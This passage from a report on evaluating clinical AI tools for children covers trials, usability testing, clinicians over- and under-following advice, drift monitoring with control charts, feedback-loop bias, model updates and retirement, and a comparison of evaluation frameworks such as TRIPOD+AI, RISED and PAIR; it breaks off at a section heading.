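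The study began in March 2025 and is due to finish in March 2027, and SickKids lists it as still recruiting. SickKids' *AI helps predict and prevent chemotherapy-induced vomiting for kids with cancer* confirms that staff now use the model in care but gives no figures for its effect on vomiting. The hospital appears to have published no outcome results yet.

### A trial of written advice in Kenya

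In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a newer trial of AI Consult, a tool that uses the language model GPT-4o to check clinicians' notes during a visit. The trial took place in ordinary primary care from April to July 2025, in 16 clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. The clinicians were clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a doctor. The analysis covered 9,347 patients, of whom 3,553 (38%) were under 18.

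The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers instead of patients, because an officer who saw the tool's advice for one patient could remember it when treating the next. An expert panel judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose officers did not. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

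Adjusting for the clinic reversed the direction of the result because the two groups of officers saw different proportions of their patients at each clinic. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At another, the numbers were 90 and 585. The adjustment is sensible, but a result that changes direction after it is weak evidence of a benefit. Failure was also rare, which left little room for improvement.

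The tool had a clearer effect on the written record. Reviewers of 2,000 visits were more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan in notes from officers who used it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Better decisions may eventually improve health, but a tool that comments on notes can also improve the notes without changing much else. In the trial, officers diagnosed malnutrition in 38% of the young children assessed with the tool and 36% of those assessed without it, a difference that was not significant.

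A single case, however convincing, can't show how often the tool finds something important or how often it misleads. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer credits the tool with catching a child's condition that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment, so the child may well have benefited.

### Will staff use the tool well?

Usability testing should begin before a trial, while the design is still easy to change. Before building its deterioration tool, the ACCORD team at Children's Healthcare of Atlanta asked nurses what would make their work easier. The team plans to put vital signs, blood results and alerts on one screen inside the existing patient record. A cancer specialist on the project, quoted by Georgia Tech, asks how staff will distinguish what the algorithm flags as important from "what is just always there". A child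 with cancer may have abnormal blood counts for months, so an explanation that lists them every day soon becomes useless.

Users can also ask for uses the developers have not tested. *Clinical Needs Assessment of a Machine Learning–Based Asthma Management Tool* describes interviews in which clinicians wanted A-GPS, a system developed at the Mayo Clinic, to cover children who wheezed or used inhalers but had no diagnosis of asthma. The request is reasonable, but the developers would need to test the predictions again in those children.

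A-GPS also shows why a trial should separate the effect of the prediction from that of the other information provided with it. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted clinical decision support for childhood asthma management*, researchers randomised 184 children and sent reports to the clinicians of 90 every three months. Each report combined a predicted risk of an asthma attack with a summary of the child's record. A busy clinician could find the summary useful and ignore the prediction. Adding a third group whose clinicians received only the summary would reveal this, whereas a comparison with usual care alone would not.

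For the sepsis alert, a usability test could use a training room and invented patients. Nurses would look after several patients at once while a colleague interrupted them, as on a real shift. Observers would record how long each nurse took to notice a flag and any mistakes the nurse made, such as opening the wrong child's record or reading a low score as reassurance. *Real-World Barriers to and Facilitators of Implementing AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Lee, 2026) reports that poor fit with daily work is a common barrier in live use. That review covers all of medicine and found only nine studies that explicitly reported what had helped or hindered a tool.

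#### Following wrong advice and ignoring good advice

Staff who trust a tool too much may follow it when it is wrong. Suppose doctors diagnose 80% of cases correctly on their own, 90% when the tool gives correct advice and 60% when it gives wrong advice. If the tool is right in a proportion p of cases, their accuracy with it is 90p + 60(1 − p) per cent, which exceeds 80% only if p is greater than two-thirds. A tool that is right in 90% of cases raises their overall accuracy to 87%, but patients whose doctors get wrong advice are still more likely to be misdiagnosed than they would have been without the tool.

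A hospital can test how the tool's advice changes doctors' decisions by giving them invented cases, some with correct advice, some with deliberately wrong advice and some with none. The wrong advice should be plausible, such as a tenfold dosing error or a reassuring score for a baby with early sepsis. Results from experienced specialists may not apply to trainees on a night shift, so both groups should take part.

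Ignoring good advice can be just as common. In the Kenyan trial, experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool had raised its most serious type of alert. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe in 918 cases and as unsafe to some degree in 42. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the officers' choice unjustified in 716 cases, and they had rated the advice as safe in at least 634 of those. These figures include adults, but they suggest that failing to follow safe advice is a larger problem than following unsafe advice, and training staff only to be suspicious of the tool would not address it.

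### Simulating the care pathway before launch

Before paying for a trial, a hospital can use a computer model of its wards to estimate whether a tool is likely to help. *In Silico Evaluation of Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Lam, 2026) found 886 studies that proposed or evaluated decision support, but only 21 that simulated the care pathway around the tool. None of the 21 focused on children's care.

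A common method is discrete-event simulation. The program creates imaginary patients who arrive at realistic times, wait for staff and take up staff time. It then adds the tool's alerts, including the false ones, and measures how long everyone waits. For the sepsis alert, 15 flagged children a day at ten minutes each would take two and a half hours of a senior doctor's time. That may be manageable on average, but children tend to arrive together in the evening. A simulation could estimate how often the doctor would miss the 30-minute target and how much longer other sick children would wait.

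Some useful simulations need only simple arithmetic. The table below applies the Vanderbilt figures to different versions of the service, assuming that the drug halves the risk of a clot and that the children who had no review were similar to those who had one.

| Version of the service | Children treated | Clots prevented |
|---|---|---|
| As it ran | 74 | about 2 |
| Reviews every day, same acceptance | 147 | about 4 |
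| Weekday reviews, all advice accepted | 287 | about 8 |
| Reviews every day, all advice accepted | 571 | about 16 |

Even the last version would prevent only about a fifth of the 77 clots. If the team had roughly estimated from past records how many children were unsuitable for the treatment, it could have seen before the trial that a 40% reduction was unrealistic. It could then have looked for a treatment suitable for more of the flagged children, or planned a larger trial.

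The share of alerts that clinicians will follow is the hardest number to estimate in advance. Only five of the 21 simulations in Lam's review included any factors related to clinicians, such as how likely they were to see an alert and follow it. A hospital should therefore simulate a wide range of acceptance rates, perhaps from 20% to 80%, and replace it with the observed rate after a few weeks of live use on one ward. If the tool is worthwhile only when staff follow nearly every alert, the hospital should redesign the response to alerts before starting a full trial.

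## Monitoring the tool after it goes live

A trial measures a tool over a fixed period, but a hospital may use it for years. During that time, drift can make the model less accurate. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice* (Faust, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of drift. The outcome can become more or less common, as flu does in winter. The inputs can change, for example when doctors start to order a different blood test. The link between inputs and outcome can also change, so that the same vital signs mean a different risk. Recalibration may be enough when only the outcome's frequency has changed, but a changed link usually calls for a new model.

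### What drifts in a children's hospital

Every winter, respiratory syncytial virus (RSV) puts many wheezing babies in hospital. A deterioration model then scores many more young children with fast breathing, so alerts rise even if the software is working properly. Tweedy and colleagues ran P-WIN only from January to April and acknowledge that a longer run might show further seasonal effects.

A new vaccine can cause a more lasting change. If it prevents most hospital admissions for RSV, babies who still arrive with breathing trouble are more likely to have something else, and a model trained on data from before the vaccine may estimate their risk wrongly.

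A new definition can change which children are labelled as having the outcome, even when the children themselves are no different. A hospital that switched from the 2005 sepsis criteria to the Phoenix criteria would immediately record far fewer cases, and its alert's positive predictive value would drop. For the first few months after the switch, evaluators should label the same children under both definitions so that they can separate the effect of the new definition from a real decline in the alert's performance.

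New record software can make a tool less accurate overnight. *Stable clinical risk prediction against distribution shift in electronic health records* followed a model trained on patients up to the end of 2013. Its AUROC for heart failure and stroke declined slowly, then fell quickly between October and December 2015, just after US hospitals had switched to new diagnosis codes. At the Mayo Clinic, Faust and colleagues noticed that tests for troponin, a marker of heart damage, seemed to be getting rarer. In fact, the laboratory had adopted a new code that the model's software didn't recognise. The team linked the new code to the old input and did not need to retrain the model. Both examples come from adult care, but a children's hospital would have a similar problem if new software stored babies' weights in grams instead of kilograms.

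### Four signals and how fast they arrive

| Signal | What to watch | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Missing, out-of-range or shifted values; failed data requests | Minutes to a day |
| Outputs | Number of scores, their distribution, alerts per patient-day | About a day |
| Clinician responses | Share of alerts acted on, time to respond, reasons for overriding | Days to weeks |
| Outcomes | Sensitivity, PPV and calibration, by age band | Weeks to months |

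Every night, according to Yan and colleagues, software in the PREDICT programme at SickKids compares the past month's inputs and predictions with those from the model's development, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. The software also tracks the share of values that are missing or out of range, and the team measures sensitivity, PPV and AUROC once outcomes are known. A month-long window is good for finding slow changes, but a fault that began yesterday affects only about a thirtieth of the data, so a hospital also needs a daily count.

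Fixed limits for such measures can mislead. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy* gives the example of triggering an alert when the population stability index exceeds 0.25. To calculate this index, an analyst divides the scores into bands, multiplies the change in each band's share by the logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old, and adds up the results. Suppose 80% of children used to have low scores, 15% medium and 5% high, and the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%:

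(0.60 − 0.80) × ln(0.60/0.80) + (0.25 − 0.15) × ln(0.25/0.15) + (0.15 − 0.05) × ln(0.15/0.05) = 0.22

The share of children with high scores has tripled, which could triple the number of alerts, but the index is still below the limit.

Some teams can monitor only a model's inputs and outputs. The Mayo model predicts which adult inpatients need palliative care, but the team never finished the data link that would have shown who received it. The team instead monitored the 126 inputs and the distribution of scores. It ranked the inputs by their importance to the model so that a shift in a trivial one would not trigger an investigation. Over two years, the average score rose by 0.005% a day, which Faust and colleagues call functionally small. If they mean percentage points, the total rise is about 3.7 points, which is not small for a model that scores most patients near zero.

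*A Perspective on a Quality Management System for AI/ML-Based Clinical Decision Support* describes a similar arrangement for Sleep Well Baby, a tool that uses vital signs to estimate whether a newborn is asleep. Nobody regularly measures the babies' sleep in any other way, so its dashboard shows the share of valid requests and the distribution of predicted sleep states.

A model with fewer inputs is easier to monitor. Tweedy and colleagues also tested a version of P-WIN that used 12 variables instead of 550. It caught 69% of events and the full model caught 73%, but the difference was not significant. A hospital with few technical staff might reasonably accept the lower detection rate in exchange for far fewer data feeds that can break.

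How often clinicians act on alerts shows whether the tool still has any effect. If nurses acted on 80% of alerts in the first month and 40% in the sixth, children would get half the benefit even if the model were just as accurate. A falling response rate can also be an early sign of drift, because nurses may notice a run of false alarms before outcome data are available.

### A control chart for alerts

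Alert counts vary from day to day by chance, so the team needs to know how much variation is normal. A control chart plots the daily count with an upper and a lower limit, usually three standard deviations from the expected value. P-WIN produced 0.21 alerts per patient-day, so a unit with 96 patients would get about 20 a day. If alerts occur independently, the standard deviation of a count is the square root of its average:

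20 ± 3 × √20 = 20 ± 13.4, or about 7 and 33

A day with 6 or fewer alerts, or 34 or more, would call for an investigation. An unchanged tool would produce such a day about once a year by chance.

The daily chart quickly reveals a broken data feed, because the count drops to zero, but it is less sensitive to moderate changes. *A Tutorial on Clinical Speech AI Development* (2024) cites a finding that alerts from early sepsis models rose by 43% during the COVID-19 outbreak. A rise of that size would raise the daily average from 20 to about 29, and the count would still fall inside the limits on roughly four days in five. A chart of weekly totals, with limits of about 105 and 175, would almost certainly show the change in the first full week.

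For smaller shifts, a team can use a cumulative sum chart, which adds up each day's deviation from the expected value, so small differences in the same direction accumulate. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* tested such charts on software that reads chest X-rays, adjusting for patients' age and sex. The system kept its raw data for only 30 days, and at one site the researchers extracted their data too late to repeat the analysis. A hospital should keep the tool's inputs and scores for at least as long as it takes to learn the outcomes.

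In paediatrics, the expected value has to change with the season. If an emergency department's winter workload raises the expected count from 20 to 30, the correct limits are about 14 and 46, and a chart based on summer counts would give false signals on many January days. The team can plot alerts per patient-day or compare each week with the same week in earlier years. Alert counts also vary more than the square-root rule assumes, because one very sick child can cause several alerts, so limits based on the variation seen in the silent trial are safer.

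### Why outcome checks are slow

Alert counts can't show whether the alerts are right. For that the team needs outcomes, and serious outcomes in children are rare. Suppose a tool's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%. The number of events needed for an 80% chance of detecting the fall, using a two-sided test at the 5% level and the normal approximation, is:

[1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1) + 0.84 × √(0.7 × 0.3)]² / (0.9 − 0.7)² = about 24

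A hospital with two events a week would need 12 weeks, during which the tool would miss about seven children instead of two or three. The hospital would need 86 events, or 43 weeks, to detect a fall from 90% to 80%.

A simple rule of investigating if the tool misses six or more of 24 consecutive events gives nearly the same result. A tool that catches 70% of events would trigger the rule 77% of the time, and one that still catches 90% would trigger it 3% of the time. With four checks a year, an unchanged tool would have about a one in nine chance of causing at least one false alarm. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues for formal tests of this kind because clinicians' current checks tend to be manual, sporadic and based on average performance.

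A performance chart can look stable because it has too little data to show a change. In *Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool*, Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues (2023) followed a model in Amsterdam that predicts whether an adult's blood culture will grow bacteria. They charted its AUROC, AUPRC and Brier score each month for a year, covering 3,035 visits. The average AUROC was 0.78, and no point on any chart went outside the limits, although the share of patients admitted to hospital fell significantly. They conclude that the model is robust. But only about 34 cultures a month were positive, so chance alone would give the monthly AUROC a standard deviation of about 0.05. Three-standard-deviation limits would then run from roughly 0.63 to 0.93, and a real fall to 0.70 could have gone unnoticed for months.

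The problem is worse for a single age group. According to *Emerging algorithmic bias*, hospitals currently monitor and update models for the whole patient population. If infants have a quarter of the events in the example above, the team would need 48 weeks to detect a fall to 70% in infants alone. The team should therefore individually review each infant the tool misses rather than wait for a statistical result.

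### How a successful alert can look like a failing one

Suppose 100 children would deteriorate without treatment and the tool flags 80 of them. Staff treat the flagged children and prevent half of those 80 events. The recorded events are now 40 that the tool flagged and 20 that it missed, so apparent sensitivity falls from 80% to 67% (40/60), although the model is as accurate as before. If the tool flagged 800 children in total, its apparent positive predictive value also falls, from 10% to 5%. If treatment prevented every flagged event, only the missed events would remain and apparent sensitivity would be zero.

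The opposite error, in which a model looks accurate because doctors acted on its prediction, is more dangerous. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* illustrates it with an invented patient who has severe lung failure after a stem cell transplant. A model predicts a 9% chance of survival. The doctors require at least 10% before using ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, so they withhold it. The patient dies, and the prediction looks correct. When the developers retrain the model on such cases, it predicts even lower survival for the next patient.

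*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows mathematically that, in the setting it studies, a model that is well calibrated both before and after launch is not useful for treatment decisions, because acting on its predictions has not changed patients' outcomes. It also shows that worse discrimination after launch may be a sign of benefit. A monitoring team therefore shouldn't treat a stable AUROC as proof of safety or a falling one as proof of failure.

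#### Remedies and what they cost

The most reliable remedy is to hide the alerts for a random share of children and measure the tool's accuracy in that group. The usual-care group in the Vanderbilt blood-clot trial allowed such a measurement. But if the tool works, some children whose alerts are hidden will have events that staff could have prevented. A hospital with two events a week that hid alerts for 10% of children would need 120 weeks to collect 24 events. At a sensitivity of 80%, the tool would have flagged about 19 of these, and if treatment prevents half of flagged events, staff could have prevented about ten. Few ethics boards would accept this once a trial had shown a benefit.

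A second option is to correct for treatment statistically. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) explains that ordinary measures of accuracy are biased after launch unless analysts account for how likely each patient was to receive treatment. This correction doesn't require withholding alerts from any child, but it does require good records of who received treatment and why. It also depends on how well the treatment works, which hospitals often don't know. In the example, with 40 flagged and 20 missed events, the true sensitivity is 80% if treatment prevents half of flagged events, 73% if it prevents a quarter and 67% if it prevents none.

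Evaluators could also count a flag as correct if the child either deteriorated or received the treatment meant to prevent it. This takes little effort, but it also counts an alert as correct when the alert causes needless treatment. Yan and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a model automatically orders a test and the label is whether the test was ordered, so the model would always appear to be right.

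The simplest check is to count missed events per 1,000 admissions. Alerts don't change the care of children the tool didn't flag, so treatment distorts this count much less. In the example, the successful tool misses 20 children, while a tool with the same apparent sensitivity but a true sensitivity that had fallen to 67% would miss 33. The count also rises when sicker children arrive, so the team has to read it alongside measures of severity. Yan and colleagues regard the problem as an open research question.

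### How quickly models age

The size of drift varies greatly between tasks. Guo, Steinberg and colleagues (2023), in *EHR foundation models improve robustness in the presence of temporal distribution shift*, trained models on patients admitted to Stanford's hospital from 2009 to 2012 and tested them on admissions up to 2021. A conventional logistic regression got clearly worse at predicting long stays and transfers to intensive care, but not at predicting death. When a logistic regression instead used patient summaries produced by a foundation model, AUROC fell by an average of 3% after five to nine years, compared with 7% without the foundation model.

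Readmission within 30 days was an exception to that average, as the foundation model lost more than the conventional one (7.3% compared with 4.4%). Calibration was also mixed, and sometimes worse with the foundation model, so a hospital that uses one still has to check the predicted risks. All the patients in the prediction tests were adults.

Later work doesn't settle the question for children. Guo and colleagues' 2024 study, which included SickKids patients, did not test drift over time. But it showed that further training an existing foundation model needed 60–90% less patient data than building one from scratch, which would make updates easier.

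*Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) tests a training method designed to resist drift. At Duke, a model trained only on the most recent year lost 11.5% of its performance within two years, the largest short-term loss of any method, so training on only the newest data may not keep performance stable. Another method lost only 1.8% over eight years but had the lowest worst-case AUROC, 0.731. Because a model's performance can be stable but poor, a hospital should compare models' performance in each year as well as their decline.

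Some models hardly drift for years. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model used across the US Veterans health system. It therefore makes little sense to retrain every model on a fixed schedule without checking whether its performance has changed.

### What hospitals have published

Few studies describe how tools are monitored in real use. For *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026), El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues searched four databases up to February 2026, found 1,214 records, read 153 papers in full and included 18. Judging by the reviewers' descriptions, only about three of the 18 tracked the errors of tools in routine clinical use. They covered software that detects bleeding in the brain, a group of radiology tools and an assessment of skin lesions. The others include silent trials,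 tests of monitoring methods on past data, external validations and studies of how hospitals govern AI.

The review names only one paediatric tool, the SickKids hydronephrosis model, which it includes for its silent trial. It found no trial that compared one way of monitoring with another, so nobody has shown that any particular system of charts and committees makes patients safer. It left out preprints, regulators' databases and hospitals' own reports, so it may have missed some monitoring. Its most useful finding is that monitoring average accuracy is not enough. In one included study, calibration worsened while discrimination stayed fairly stable, and in another, clinically important changes in the data barely affected overall performance.

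Apart from quarterly data from Fudan University in Shanghai, no children's hospital appears to have published regular monitoring results for a machine-learning tool whose output clinicians see. SickKids comes close, but Yan and colleagues describe how its monitoring works without reporting its results. The programme's web page, *PREDICT*, lists seven key publications, none of which reports monitoring results after launch. At Great Ormond Street, Rigny and colleagues grouped their results by month, but for only six months and with the predictions hidden from clinicians. Philadelphia also hid P-WIN's predictions from clinicians during its 90-day run. These hospitals have shown that they can collect the necessary data, but not yet what happens to a paediatric tool over several years of use.

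### Who reviews the signals

Regulators leave most of the details of monitoring to hospitals. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that the FDA and European authorities stress the need for monitoring but don't specify how to detect drift.

The Mayo team offers a practical example. Four analysts take month-long turns checking the dashboard every Monday and Thursday. A check takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong, which adds up to about 9 to 17 hours a year. The person who built the model is not on the rota because they have to retrain it when necessary. The team tells clinicians about problems with a colour code. Blue means normal operation, green means a minor change to the screen, yellow means scores may be out of date, and red means staff should not use the tool until the team has fixed it.

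Two checks a week may suit palliative care, but a sepsis alert could fail on a Friday and miss children all weekend. It needs automatic alarms and someone on call. For the emergency department alert specified earlier, the hospital could agree on these rules before launch:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Scores stop, or a vital sign is missing for most children | Pause the alert at once and rely on the nurses' sepsis screen |
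| Daily alerts go outside the control limits | Check the data feed the same day |
| Staff act on fewer than half the alerts for a month | Ask staff why, and review the threshold |
| The tool misses six or more of 24 consecutive cases | Review every missed case within a week, and pause if the model is at fault |
| A wrong score may have contributed to serious harm | Pause until the investigation ends |

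These limits are illustrative. A senior clinician on each shift should have authority to pause the tool without waiting for a committee. Nurses need to keep doing their own screening while the alert is live, because otherwise a pause would leave children with no screening.

Some published performance limits are poorly chosen. *Ensuring fair, safe, and interpretable artificial intelligence-based prediction tools*, from adult cancer care, allows a model to stay in use if its AUROC is within 0.10 of the validated value, so a model could fall from 0.80 to 0.70 without being withdrawn. *Time-split validation and cross-platform transferability of an explainable MALDI-TOF MS machine-learning model* sets limits that are too strict. It sets the alarm for a laboratory tool at the level of performance already observed, so an unchanged tool would fall below each target about half the time by chance,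 and every alarm leads to retraining.

### Updates, rollback and retirement

When performance falls, the team should check the data for faults before changing the model, because retraining on faulty data would build the fault into the new version. Retraining on data collected after launch is also risky because the new version may learn that children with certain signs usually do well, when they did well only because the old version's alerts led to treatment. The new version would then stop flagging these children.

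Before an update goes live, the team should compare it with the current version on recent patients outside the training data, with separate results by age. It should then run the new version silently alongside the old one on the same current patients. A clinician can review the children whom only one version flags. This shows what the update would change much sooner than comparing AUROCs would. Updates from a supplier need the same checks. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a statement by five radiology societies, warns hospitals not to assume that a new version's improvements will carry over to their own patients. For tools that answer in text, the hospital can run its fixed set of test cases through each new version and have clinicians mark the replies again.

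The team should keep the old version ready to run, together with its threshold and data-preparation code, so that they can switch back to it within minutes, which is called a rollback. A rollback needs the old version's inputs, so it won't work if the hospital's new record system has replaced them.

Yan and colleagues expect some models to be useful for only a limited time, because their accuracy declines beyond repair, a better method appears or clinical practice changes. For example, a model that predicts vomiting would have little purpose if every child were given a drug that prevented nearly all vomiting. A hospital should also retire a tool that staff no longer act on, or one it can no longer afford to monitor. El Arab and colleagues found little direct evidence of how hospitals retire models. The main danger is that staff have come to depend on the alerts. The hospital should therefore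 retrain them in the older method before it switches the tool off, and keep counting missed events for several months afterwards.

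## Choosing among evaluation frameworks and checklists

A hospital that wants to check a tool at every stage, from its intended use to its retirement, can start from a published list instead of writing its own. Evans, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare practitioner involvement in data-driven clinical decision support development and evaluation*, found 32 general frameworks in searches up to September 2024 and left out those written for a single specialty. Lists called "frameworks" have different purposes, so a tool can do well on one and still be unfit for use.

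### Reporting a study, judging it and deciding to deploy

A reporting guideline lists what researchers should disclose about a study. A risk-of-bias tool helps a reader judge whether the study's methods could have made its results misleading. A deployment checklist helps a hospital decide whether to start using a decision support system.

Suppose researchers split their records at random, so that some children are in both the training set and the test set, and they report this openly. They have followed the reporting guideline, because readers can see what they did. A risk-of-bias tool would still mark the study down for this leakage. If the researchers repeat the test without the overlap and get an AUROC of only 0.60, the new study may be free of bias, but a hospital should probably refuse to use the model.

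Evans and colleagues sorted their 32 frameworks into 15 on methods, 12 on reporting and five on appraising published studies. They warn that researchers may use a reporting guideline in place of a methods guide when no methods guide exists. Reviewers can also turn a reporting guideline into a score. *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* scores each study on how many items it reports from DECIDE-AI, a guideline for early clinical tests. This is a reasonable way to measure how complete the papers are, but a high score doesn't mean that the tool worked.

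The main risk-of-bias tool for prediction models is PROBAST+AI. *Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes* describes how it works. Reviewers answer 16 questions about how researchers developed the model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the participants, the inputs, the outcome and the analysis. In the evaluation part, a single answer of "no" or "probably no" indicates a high risk of bias in that area. DATA-CARE is a similar but narrower tool for scoring studies of monitoring data from paediatric intensive care.

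Missing information makes these tools hard to use. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* used the older version of PROBAST, in the expectation that the AI version would mostly record gaps in the papers' reporting, not demonstrated bias. A hospital is in a better position than a reviewer because it can ask the supplier for the missing details before it buys.

### General guidelines, stage by stage

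TRIPOD+AI, which replaced the 2015 version of TRIPOD, is the guideline for studies that build a model or measure its accuracy. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items, or 52 counting the sub-items. Researchers should define each input and when staff measured it, justify the number of patients, and report accuracy with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. If they gave extra weight to rare events, they should explain why and describe any later correction of the predicted risks. Collins and colleagues state that the checklist does not prescribe how to develop or test a model and is not a tool for grading quality.

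DECIDE-AI applies once clinicians begin to use a system's output in small live studies. It has 17 items specific to AI and ten that would suit any clinical study. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* lists DECIDE-AI's main concerns as clinical usefulness, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. A two-month test of a deterioration alert on one ward would have too few events to show whether children fared better. It could still show whether nurses understood the alert and what went wrong when they used it, both of which researchers are expected to report under DECIDE-AI.

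CONSORT-AI, published in 2020, covers reports of randomised trials, and its companion SPIRIT-AI covers trial protocols. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, researchers following CONSORT-AI should describe how people and the AI worked together, what skills the users needed and any lessons from the errors. Such details matter because outcomes alone can hide how a tool was used. If the researchers in the Vanderbilt blood-clot trial had reported only the number of clots, readers would not have known how seldom doctors followed the advice.

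*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Feragen and colleagues, 2023) groups 30 best practices under six principles: fairness, universality, traceability, usability, robustness and explainability. It covers a tool's whole life, from design to monitoring, and gives advice on what to do as well as what to report. It is useful to a team still designing a tool. A hospital considering a finished product can't carry out many of the design steps itself, but it can ask whether the supplier did.

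### RISED and the effect of moving the threshold

None of these guidelines gives a numerical limit that a tool has to meet. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *RISED*, do, and they supply software that runs the tests. The name stands for reliability, inclusivity, sensitivity, equity and deployability. "Sensitivity" has an unusual meaning here. Instead of the share of sick patients whom the tool flags, it refers to how much the tool's decisions change when someone moves the threshold:

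Flip rate = patients who change between flagged and unflagged ÷ all patients

By default, the software tries 17 thresholds from 10% to 90% and takes the highest flip rate. The model passes if the whole 95% confidence interval is below 10% and fails if the whole interval is above 10%. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. The highest flip rate was 49.1% in a large set of US hospital records of people with diabetes. It was 64.2% in a national telephone survey that was used to predict heart disease after dropping its questions on high blood pressure and cholesterol. The real datasets consist largely of adults, so these results do not show how paediatric tools would perform.

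The flip rate is the share of patients whose scores lie between the old threshold and the new one, so it can mislead when the outcome is rare, as it usually is in children. In the example hospital from earlier, 100 of 10,000 admissions end in deterioration, and the alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If the scores follow the same bell curves and the model is well calibrated, the alert fires at a predicted risk of about 1.6%.

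| Threshold (predicted risk) | Children flagged | Deteriorating children flagged | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | about 1,510 | 86 | 4.4% |
| 1.6% (in use) | 1,070 | 80 | – |
| 3% | about 630 | 70 | 4.4% |
| 90% | 2 | 2 | 10.7% |

Moving the threshold to 1% or 3% changes the number of alerts by about 40%, which staff would notice, but the flip rate stays well below the 10% limit. The model still fails RISED's default test because of its result at 90%, a threshold no ward would choose. A hospital would learn more by testing only the thresholds it might use and counting the alerts and missed children at each.

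Bellibatlu and colleagues describe their limits as starting values that users should adjust. They justify the 10% limit by saying that a larger change would be substantial, and they do not derive the number from data. Another limit allows a gap of at most 0.05 between the AUROCs of the best and worst subgroups. With 20 events in each of five age bands, the example model would usually exceed that limit by chance even if it worked equally well at every age. The option of an inconclusive verdict is helpful here, because a small hospital that gets one will know it needs more data. In the paper's table of 11 tools, only RISED covers all five areas, but those areas are taken from RISED itself.

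### Three frameworks written for children

ACCEPT-AI is mainly for people who do research with children's data, though it is also meant for clinicians, regulators and policymakers. Muralidharan, Burgart and colleagues wrote it at Stanford and published it in *Recommendations for the use of pediatric data in artificial intelligence* (2023). It has about 50 recommendations in six sections: age, communication, consent and assent, equity, protection of data, and technological considerations. Assent is a child's own agreement, which researchers seek in addition to a parent's legal consent.

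Nearly half of the recommendations are about communication, consent and data protection. For example, researchers should record who gave consent and under what family circumstances, such as when a child is in state custody. The recommendations about age are the most useful for an evaluator. Researchers should report each child's age at enrolment, and developmental age where available. They should also state whether they trained or tested the model on adults, children or both, and, if both, why. Muralidharan and colleagues give the example of a public set of chest X-rays without age labels. A team that trains on it can't tell how many images are of children, so it can't check whether the model treats them differently.

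*Ethical considerations in AI for child health* (Chng, Tern and colleagues, 2025) presents PEARL-AI, an ethics checklist based on UNICEF guidance and written for clinicians, academics, administrators and developers. It has 23 actions under six headings, and the user marks each one as complete, partial, absent or not applicable. Some concern safety, such as keeping a person in control and documenting when a model should expire. Others concern children's rights, such as letting young people reverse their parents' consent once they are old enough. Under another item, developers should avoid models that people can't interpret, particularly for irreversible decisions. F-WIN, the Philadelphia deterioration model with 647 variables, would probably rate poorly on that item even if it warned of more events than a simple score.

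PAIR is the only one of the three designed mainly for a hospital about to introduce a tool. Sezgin and Boch, of Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, intend it for clinicians, health system leaders, regulators, developers and funders. The framework has seven domains.

| PAIR domain | What should be in place |
|---|---|
| Ethics, consent and governance | An oversight group that includes families, rules for telling families about the tool, and a way for clinicians to override it |
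| Population and data | Data that match the children who will use the tool, with results by developmental stage |
| Validation and testing | Evidence of accuracy, usefulness and safety |
| Workflow integration | A connection to the record system, manageable alerts, and privacy for adolescents |
| Economics and sustainability | Money and staff for upkeep, and criteria for retiring the tool |
| Low-resource adaptability | Suitability for smaller clinics, schools or rural sites where the hospital plans to use it there |
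| Transparent reporting | A clear intended use, known limitations and a record of versions |

The validation domain includes discrimination (how well the model separates children with and without the outcome), calibration and clinical usefulness. It also includes separate results by age and subgroup, and validation in other settings. Where feasible, the hospital should test the tool prospectively during normal work and record its effects on safety and workflow. Clinicians should try the tool before launch, as should caregivers and adolescents if they will use it, so that evaluators can see when people override it or trust it too much. A companion checklist gives example maturity levels that each hospital can adapt.

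These frameworks can give conflicting answers about the same project. Suppose a team trains a sepsis model on records of a million past emergency visits, with names removed, and an ethics board waives consent because nobody could contact every family. PAIR leaves consent for such data to ethics boards and data agreements. Under ACCEPT-AI, the team should explain how it removed the children's identities and whether families can later withdraw the data. PEARL-AI states that parents must consent to the collection, use or storage of younger children's data, so a strict user would mark that action as absent. The hospital should settle this with its ethics board and lawyers, because choosing a different checklist won't change its legal duties.

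### The same ward alert under TRIPOD+AI and PAIR

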